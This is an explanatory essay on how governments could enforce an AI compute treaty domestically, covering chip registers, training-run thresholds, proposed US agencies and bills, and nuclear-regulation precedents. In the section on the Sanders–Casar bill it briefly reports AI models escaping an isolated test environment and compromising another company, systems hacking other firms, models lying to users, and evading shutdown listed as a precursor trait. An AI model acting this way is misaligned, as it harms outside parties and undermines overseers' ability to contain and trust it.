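# National enforcement of an AI treaty: inspection agencies, chip-factory inspection and penalties

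## What would an AI treaty require a government to enforce at home?

Since 2023 several researchers and advocacy groups have drafted international treaties that would limit how large an AI system anyone may train, but no such treaty is in force. The drafts measure size by compute, the computing power used to train or run a system, because large amounts of it require expensive, specialised chips that governments can count and monitor. The drafters fear that companies will build AI systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control such systems, and they want the largest training runs to stop until someone does.

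A treaty binds the states that join it, but companies do most of the AI training. Each member government would therefore need its own law, and officials to apply it, before the treaty changed what a company may do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest draft treaties and gives an idea of how much that law would have to contain. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, for a coalition led by the United States and China.

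### From a duty on states to a duty on companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for requiring governments to enforce a treaty at home. It obliges each member to prohibit "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" from doing what it forbids states to do, and to pass penal legislation to that end, according to a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Bond v. United States*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's 2014 judgment in *Bond v. United States*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Convention creates obligations only for states and yields no enforceable federal law until Congress passes implementing legislation, the national law that turns a treaty duty into a rule for companies and individuals. Congress had passed that legislation in 1998.

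A president cannot fill the gap alone. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* (2014) recounts that in Medellín v. Texas, the Supreme Court refused to let the President give rulings of the International Court of Justice domestic force on his own authority, and left that choice to Congress. Opinio Juris' *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013) gives the general American rule that even a "self-executing" treaty, which courts can apply without a further statute, cannot create a federal crime. However precise an AI treaty's wording, American prosecutors could not charge anyone with violating it until Congress made the violation a crime.

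The 2014 case also shows the risk of leaving a statute's reach implicit. Carol Anne Bond had attacked another person with toxic chemicals, and federal prosecutors secured her conviction under the 1998 act. The Court unanimously reversed it. According to *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority* (Bettauer, 2014), six justices accepted that the act's words covered what she did, but presumed that Congress had not meant to take over a purely local crime. A commentator in Marquette Law School's *US Supreme Court Review* (2014) concluded that Congress must now give "ultra-clear evidence" when it wants an implementing law to enter a field traditionally left to the states. A data centre with thousands of chips probably raises no such difficulty, but someone with a rack of chips in an outbuilding might. If Congress wants an AI statute to cover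 that person, it would do well to say so explicitly.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1998 act and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. However, their draft agreement requires states to pass statutes only to penalize forbidden AI research. This requirement is in Article IX, which also calls for a domestic agency. On training and chips, each state undertakes to "ban and prohibit" or to "ensure", and chooses its own means.

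### What the MIRI draft agreement would control

The draft sets most of its limits in two units, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. The H100-equivalent compares AI chips by speed. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (the FP16 format). The draft defines an AI chip as a processor designed mainly for training or running AI systems, but it also includes hardware built for other purposes that can be repurposed for AI. It leaves the exact boundary, which a criminal court would need, to an annex that nobody has written yet.

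The draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. The draft separately bans post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. No law can recall those copies, so the drafters try to stop people from improving them.

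These limits would restrict ordinary commercial work. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed ceiling, and that model was already slightly behind the leading models in August 2025.

The treaty defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work jointly on a task. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore qualify, even if they are not connected. Under Article V, each state has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every such cluster, bring it into a declared and monitored facility, and submit a register of locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It must update the register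 at least every 90 days, and must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken or surplus chips count as working chips until international officials have overseen their destruction and received a certificate of it.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic because the draft's own appendix on locating chips sets a slower timetable. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters only by the second year. The two timetables are partly compatible, since the appendix also expects owners to have reported all covered clusters by day 100, which would leave the remaining time for finding unreported ones. But Article V makes the state responsible for locating all of them within 120 days, so a government that signed it as it stands would very likely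 be in breach by day 121.

Two international bodies sit above the national authorities. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, collecting registers and proposing changes to definitions. Its Director-General may change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster size immediately, for up to thirty days, where delay would pose a security risk. A statute that fixes the cluster size at 16 would therefore be out of date as soon as the Director-General lowered it to 8, a change that Scher and colleagues explicitly consider. Lawmakers would probably need to let a regulator set the numbers, and to decide how much notice an owner gets before a legal holding becomes an offence.

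Translated into domestic work, the draft creates five jobs:

- registering chips
- licensing activities
- inspecting sites
- investigating suspects
- punishing violators

The register requires earlier reporting than the international deadlines suggest, because a state that must report a chip transfer 14 days ahead has to hear from the seller before then. Licensing covers chip transfers, chip destruction and the middle band of training runs. Foreign inspectors approve or refuse those runs, but only national law can make it an offence to start one without approval. The government also has to inspect declared facilities to check that they hold what their owners declared, and to investigate people who declared nothing. Without penalties, declaring would in practice be voluntary, and Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary submission could give rival states the assurance they need.

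### Why sixteen chips

The limit on chips exists to make the limit on training enforceable. An inspector cannot see a FLOP total from outside a building, whereas a cap on unmonitored hardware caps how fast anyone can run one up. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator trains in FP8, an 8-bit number format in which an H100 works about twice as fast as in FP16, and gets 50 percent of the chip's theoretical speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. The calculation then runs:

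- 16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

A cluster of 16 chips, the largest that needs no declaration, would have to run at full speed for two years to reach the prohibited level of training. The drafters accept that it could pass the 10²² FLOP threshold in a week without anyone noticing. The chip limit does much less to enforce the ban on post-training, because the same cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. A small group could download a powerful model and carry out a prohibited amount of further training on hardware it may lawfully keep at home. The authorities would need an informant or some luck to catch it.

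Officials have very little time to catch larger hidden clusters. In the drafters' table, 100 H100-equivalents reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, 1,000 take just under 12 days, and 100,000 take less than three hours. A register that owners update every 90 days cannot by itself reveal a 1,000-chip violation in progress. It can only make an undeclared cluster illegal from the start, so officials who find one don't have to prove what it was computing.

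Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all hobbyists would be unable to reach the limit. Some universities could, since MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a shorter text for general readers, compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The limit may also need to be lowered soon. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, maintaining the same level of assurance would require cutting the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would soon have to check home computers. This is the drafters' main reason for restricting research as well as hardware.

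### How far the proposals differ

Nobody has settled where the thresholds should be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the thresholds in eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification and found that only four gave figures. These were the MIRI draft and three other texts from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a complete short treaty written two years before the MIRI draft, also belongs in the comparison. The last column below converts speeds into the equivalent number of H100s at the FP16 rate.

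| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Hardware regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 1,000 H100s |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and Miotti's name is on both the lowest and the highest. Even identical thresholds can cover different training runs if they define a FLOP differently. Miotti defined it in 2023 as a 32-bit operation, so a defence lawyer could argue that a run in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic contained hardly any FLOPs. Scher and colleagues close that loophole by counting either the operations in the format used or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher.

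The choice of threshold decides how many people a national enforcement body has to police. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these data centres have no AI chips, and the estimate for those above 10 megawatts is probably too low because the data miss corporate and Chinese sites. Still, lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 multiplies the number of sites to check or rule out by at least seven and perhaps by ninety. The MIRI limit is lower still, and that few chips don't need a data centre.

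The number of models grows more slowly as the threshold falls. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast that developers would have trained 81 models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 with more than 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, so a threshold ten times lower would roughly double the count. The forecast assumes no treaty, and one company may train many models, so it is a poor guide to how many firms an agency would license. Sites and chip owners seem likely to be more work for the agency.

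There is still a serious argument for low thresholds. Nobody can tell in advance at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues would rather set the threshold too low than find out afterwards that it was too high. But Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a low threshold enables more actors to break the agreement and makes enforcement more expensive. A high initial threshold may only postpone these problems, since Miotti also expected thresholds to come down as algorithms improved.

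No government faces this choice yet. Scher and colleagues write in their abstract that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI answers that this is true of many policies until suddenly it isn't. That is a fair reason to have a text ready, but it is not evidence that the will is coming. The drafters therefore sketch a gradual route, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China, each of which would begin tracking AI hardware on its own territory. A national chip register would then come years before the treaty it is meant to serve.

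## What national enforcement bodies have been proposed?

Proposals for a national enforcement body range from half a page of treaty text to a plan for a new US government department. None is law, and most of the proposed bodies would do only some of the five jobs that the MIRI draft creates.

### The research agency in the MIRI draft

Article IX of the MIRI draft requires each state to create a domestic agency, or empower an existing one, to police AI research. The agency would stay in contact with researchers whose work borders on what the treaty forbids and tell them where the limits are. It would penalise anyone who crossed those limits, in proportion to the offence and heavily enough to deter others. It would also run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental forbidden discoveries, and send the reports to an international office, the Research Controls division.

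An enforcement agency would have to contain discoveries because the limits on hardware depend on it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, 16 chips could do the work of about 115, and the largest undeclared cluster could finish a forbidden run in about 100 days instead of two years.

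However, Article IX gives researchers little reason to report their own discoveries. The agency that receives the reports also punishes forbidden research, and the article grants researchers no immunity for doing so. A scientist who made a discovery by accident might well keep quiet if they doubted that officials would believe them. A national statute could fix this by protecting anyone who reports promptly.

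The number of people to keep in touch with is probably manageable. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. A note to Article IX cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a leading model. The agency would need to know the larger group, because people outside the top 150 could also publish useful algorithms.

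International officials would check the agency's work. They could interview researchers, monitor where former specialists live and work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Each state would have to assist them. But Article IX lists no domestic powers to enter buildings, demand records or seize equipment, and sets no rules for the agency's budget or independence. A government could arguably comply by giving the job to a small office in a ministry that also funds AI.

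Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services and domestic police to find chips, which is not one of the agency's listed duties. These bodies would use supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity data, tip-offs and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another state's request. Scher and colleagues write that the monitoring would probably combine existing legal powers with new ones, and note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and controls exports of sensitive technology. It makes sense for a treaty to leave the division of work between agencies open, because Washington and Beijing would divide it differently. Each state must still keep a single register of chips, and its implementing law would have to make someone responsible for it.

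*A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and colleagues, gives more of the enforcement powers to a single national regulator, which could stop a training run, revoke a licence and prosecute offenders. The plan bans training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would take about 117 days to reach that limit, so a regulator that knew of a run would usually have time to stop it. The power to prosecute would need adapting to each legal system. Some British regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive, bring their own criminal cases, but in the United States the Justice Department brings federal prosecutions, so an American regulator would have to refer its cases there.

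### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a government department for AI in a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 on 24 September. MeriTalk gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but that day's press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming legislation", and Forkast noted that it did not yet have a number or committee.

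Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, asked her party to put a pause and a ban first on its agenda. Both bills were still in committee after the election, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the committees, but President Trump can veto a bill. In September he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

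#### What the department would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, one-page summary). Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, 2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet,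 modify it or disable it (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Penalties would include prison terms, forced dissolution and forfeiture.

Supervised destruction is the least convincing item on the list. The bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to disempower humanity, and officials who waited until a system had that ability might be unable to destroy it. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before anyone trains such a system. The requirement to submit plans before development serves that purpose better than approval before release. A rule about public release would not have applied to a test that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which, MeriTalk reports, models broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

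The bill would also immediately pause advanced AI development. The Standard describes the pause as covering systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI ceiling. The head of the department would adjust that threshold every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Read literally, the ban on fine-tuning would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous behaviour, even though the department is supposed to supervise such work.

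Linking the end of the pause to staffing gives a lot of power to whoever controls appointments and funding. A Senate that refused to confirm a secretary could extend the pause for years. A president who opposed the pause could fill the posts quickly and have the department issue weak rules.

This is part of a wider problem with the department's independence. The president would appoint its secretary, the Hong Kong news site HK01 notes in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Congress chose a different structure for civilian nuclear power, which a five-member commission regulates. Under the bill, a president who wanted to encourage superintelligence could appoint a secretary who agreed, and that secretary could try to raise the 10²⁵ threshold at the next annual review. The advisory board could only advise against it.

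The sponsors' summaries do not list a chip register or data centre inspections among the department's duties, so it would probably have to rely on companies to report the size of their own training runs. This is a less serious problem than it would be under the MIRI draft because the bill's threshold is high, and 16 H100s would need about 20 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But 1,000 H100s would need only about 117 days, and without chip records the department would not know who owned that many. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and an agreement modelled on the MIRI draft would require those records.

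#### Whether anyone could apply the definitions

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The release of 23 September, preserved in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The new wording would no longer ban systems that only match human performance. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

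An examiner would find either part hard to apply. To decide whether a system exceeds people in most domains, somebody has to list the domains and choose the people, and comparing the system with an average adult will give a different result from comparing it with a leading specialist. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so the examiner would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

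Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, concedes that the definition is contested. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Both points seem right for a licensing regulator, which can give a company a ruling before work starts. They are weaker for a criminal offence, because a defendant is entitled to know beforehand what the law forbids. In practice, officials would rely mostly on the 10²⁵ threshold and the charter, since they can check a number and a document.

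The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The difficulty is that this category is so broad that some existing systems already seem to qualify. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current models tended to lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts, and Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their systems hacked into other companies.

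Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide also concludes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But a strict secretary could probably use the list of precursors against most of the leading models now on sale, while a lenient one could decide that a capability counts only above some level of skill. If Congress wants a particular result, it would do better to set that level in the statute or require the department to publish a test.

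#### The case for the bill and against it

The sponsors argue that companies promised to stop if their systems became unsafe and have not kept the promise. Sanders's office cites such commitments from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Casar called the technology less regulated than the average food truck, and told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporting statements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself.

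Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues give this objection some support, estimating in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. That time could be useful if negotiators were close to a treaty, but without a treaty the department would be restraining American companies while the most advanced training moved abroad.

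### Bills that rely on existing departments

Other members of Congress have proposed using an existing department instead of creating one. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, with Senator Richard Blumenthal as a cosponsor. It would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department. According to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to take part and disclose material such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million per day of violation, and records no action since the bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a programme of the same name in the same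 department, which would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control.

The Energy Department has scientists with security clearances and long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, so it is a sensible place to keep model weights. It is a less obvious choice for a neutral enforcer, because its national laboratories own some of the country's largest supercomputers and it would have to declare and inspect its own machines under a treaty. The programme also tests systems that developers bring to it, whereas a treaty enforcer would have to find developers who don't come forward.

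Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March as S. 4214, comes closer to regulating hardware. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment, and expressly ended the moratorium. It would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts (enough for roughly 20,000 H100s) that has very dense server racks or liquid cooling.

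The moratorium bill creates no new agency. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill is more specific about these investigative powers than Article IX. The Secretary of Commerce would block shipments of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

But the bill's purpose differs from a treaty's, as its reporting requirements show. Each quarterly report must cover a data centre's water use, noise, wages, cooling chemicals and energy use, among other things, but need not cover the number or type of its chips or what they are computing. The bill also does not limit the size of models that existing data centres can train, and it sets no fine or prison term for building in violation of the moratorium. An agency could reuse the bill's inspection clause for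 a treaty, but would have to rewrite the reporting requirements almost completely.

Two further texts suggest that Congress has not settled on a model. In June 2026, Representative Luz Rivas introduced H.R. 9323, a bill for a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists no cosponsors. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a draft that instead has provisions on an existing Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft also defines a category of "independent verification organization", which suggests that outside bodies would do some of the checking.

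### One department or several agencies

In September 2026 all G20 members, including the United States and China, endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI, Forkast reports. The Trump administration has also preferred voluntary measures. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may choose to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But the G20 principles favour applying each sector's existing rules, and a ban on training above a set size would not fall under any existing sector.

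Existing American agencies could take on some of the five jobs more easily than others. The closest fit for chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces chip export controls.

| Job | Nearest existing body | What a new law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | BIS, for exports | A duty to report chips that never leave the country |
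| Licensing | BIS, for exports; nobody for training runs | A licence for training, and staff able to judge applications |
| Inspecting sites | Nobody with general access to data centres | A right of entry, and inspectors who understand the hardware |
| Investigating suspects | FBI, customs and BIS agents | An offence to investigate |
| Punishing violators | Justice Department and the courts | The offences and their penalties |

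A new department would mostly duplicate existing agencies in the last two jobs, because police and customs officers already know how to follow a shipment, question a witness and preserve evidence for a trial. But licensing and inspection need people who can read training code and recognise a chip, and no agency employs many such people for that purpose.

How much a slow start matters depends on the law the body enforces. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause continues until the department is ready, so a delay would cost companies money but would not weaken the restriction. Under the MIRI draft, a department that began hiring on the first day would have little chance of meeting the 120-day deadline for finding chip clusters. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its component agencies joined the following March with their existing staff. An AI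 department would have few existing offices to absorb. A state that joined the treaty would therefore need BIS, customs and the police at first, even if it planned to replace them later.

Relying on several agencies has its own risks. Each could assume that another was watching a particular warehouse, and the chip register would be split among databases built for other purposes. But a government that wanted to favour certain companies or watch its critics would be tempted to misuse a single department with access to every data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their plan, and recommend narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Splitting the work would probably help too, since several agencies would have to cooperate in any abuse.

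The most practical option seems to be a fairly small technical regulator that keeps the register, issues licences and leads inspections, and can call on BIS, customs and the FBI for the rest. The law creating it would have to require those agencies to respond within a fixed time. Otherwise they would weigh its requests against terrorism and drug cases, and a large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run before they responded.

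## How does the Atomic Energy Act police private nuclear work?

The United States already has a specialist nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses private companies, inspects their sites and leaves suspected crimes to the FBI. Most of its powers come from the Atomic Energy Act. Congress began with a government monopoly and took almost thirty years to reach this arrangement.

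### From state monopoly to private licences

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the sole owner of all plants that produce fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Reactors that run on uranium also make plutonium, so in practice companies could not own power reactors either. The Commission also owned the fissionable material itself. It could distribute some for research or medical treatment, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to recall material from anyone who used it for anything other than their declared purpose.

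Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act with a treaty in mind. It told the Commission to give "maximum effect" to the policies in any later international arrangement, and any conflicting Commission action would lose its force. An AI statute passed before a treaty could include a similar clause, so that Congress would have less to rewrite once a treaty was agreed. The clause might not cover everything, because the MIRI draft lets the Director-General change a threshold without any legislature's approval.

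The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened the industry to private companies. A company with a licence could own and run a reactor, but the government still owned the fuel, which the Act called special nuclear material. A company licensed to hold the fuel had only the rights its licence granted, and the government could take the fuel back in a war or national emergency. Congress ended this automatic government ownership in August 1964, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Since then, companies have been able to own the material under licence.

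In 1946 the government already held nearly all the fissionable material in the country, so taking legal ownership of all of it cost little. Most AI chips, however, belong to companies. The 1946 Act promised "just compensation" to anyone whose material the government took, and the Constitution requires the same for other property. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, buying a million H100 chips would cost roughly $31 billion. Licensing the present owners would be much cheaper, and the MIRI draft assumes that approach.

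The two Acts also differ in how the Commission could extend control to new materials. Under the 1946 Act, it could classify another material as fissionable on its own authority. Under the 1954 Act, it had to find that the material could release substantial amounts of atomic energy and that the change served national defence. It then needed the President's written assent, and had to wait 30 days while a joint committee of Congress considered the decision. Owners of the newly controlled material were entitled to compensation. The 1954 procedure is a good model for adding a new type of chip to the register, but it is too slow for an emergency cut in the size limit for undeclared clusters.

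In their commentary, Scher and colleagues confuse the 1946 and 1954 Atomic Energy Acts. They attribute "the Enforcement chapter (18)" to the 1946 Act, which has 21 sections and no chapters; Chapter 18 is in the 1954 Act. They also quote the 1946 definition of secret nuclear information as part of a law "still in force", although Congress replaced that wording in 1954. The mistake is easy to make because the 1954 Act formally amended the 1946 Act by replacing its text. It barely affects their argument, since the 1946 Act also punished unauthorised disclosure with fines and prison, but anyone using these precedents to draft an AI statute should work from the 1954 text.

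### Separating the regulator from the promoter

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and policed it. The 1954 Act told the Commission to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses and gave it an Inspection Division to check whether contractors, licensees and its own employees were obeying the rules. Inspectors therefore reported serious faults to people whose job was also to make the industry grow.

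Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and established the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to ELR's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (2002). The changeover took place on 19 January 1975, according to the NRC's list of past commissioners. The NRC took over licensing and inspection, while nuclear weapons and research went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

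Putting AI enforcement in the Energy Department, which runs its own supercomputers, would bring back some of the conflict that Congress ended in 1974. The 1974 split also left a gap, because the NRC does not license most of the Energy Department's nuclear sites and the department largely oversees itself. An AI treaty could not work with a similar gap, because if American inspectors checked companies but not the national laboratories, China would reasonably suspect that forbidden training had moved there.

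The 1954 Act offers a partial model for regulating the government's own chips. Its definition of a "person" who needs a licence includes every government agency except the Commission itself. An AI law could use the same definition without the exception, so that the enforcer had to declare its own chips. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive monitoring at intelligence and military sites, but would still require some assurance that nobody is training a forbidden model there.

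Congress also tried to protect the regulator from the president. Under the 1954 Act, commissioners served staggered five-year terms, and a president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC's members have similar protection by law, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of these grounds. A commission is probably still harder to capture than a department under a single secretary, but legal protection doesn't guarantee its independence.

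### How the NRC enforces a licence

The U.S. Code bars anyone from acquiring, owning, possessing or transferring special nuclear material without a licence, so officials who find unlicensed plutonium don't have to show what the holder planned to do with it. The MIRI draft would treat an undeclared chip cluster in much the same way.

A specific licence is issued to a named applicant, while a general licence covers anyone who meets published conditions. Licensees must keep records and submit to inspection. In 1946, Congress authorised the Commission to demand regular reports from private researchers who produced fissionable material, and directed it to provide for "frequent inspections" of their work. The 1954 Act also let the Commission require reports from anyone who owned, refined or shipped uranium ore, except in quantities it considered unimportant.

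The 1974 law went further by making individual managers responsible for reporting problems. A director or responsible officer who learns of a violation, or of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, must notify the NRC. According to ELR, one who knowingly fails to do so faces a civil penalty. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers but puts no such duty on managers. Adding one would be an easy improvement, because an executive who discovered an undeclared cluster would then face personal risk for staying silent.

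The NRC also places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant, according to Scher and colleagues, who cite this as a precedent for continuous monitoring of data centres. They also point to American slaughterhouses. These are arguably the better precedent for a treaty, because they cannot operate unless federal inspection staff are present. The MIRI draft similarly requires chips to be switched off when nobody can verify how their owner is using them.

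#### Grading and punishing violations

The NRC can respond to a violation with a notice of violation, a demand for information, a civil penalty, or an order that modifies, suspends or revokes the licence. Inspectors normally assign each violation a severity level, from IV (least serious) to I (most serious). The NRC publishes examples for each level and revised several of them in February 2026, including those for imports and exports. An AI regulator could publish similar examples. Filing a chip register a week late might be level IV, and a hidden cluster with a training run under way would be level I.

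As first passed, neither the 1946 Act nor the 1954 Act let the Commission impose fines. It could revoke a licence, ask a court for an order or leave the matter to prosecutors, and none of these suits a minor but repeated violation. Congress later added civil penalties. The U.S. Code now caps them at $100,000 per violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Adjusted for inflation, the cap is $372,240, and the NRC kept it unchanged for 2026, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), a summary of the official notice.

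Before the NRC can impose a fine, the U.S. Code requires it to tell the accused in writing what they did, when they did it and which rule it broke. An individual normally gets a chance to respond, at a conference or in writing, before the NRC takes its more serious measures.

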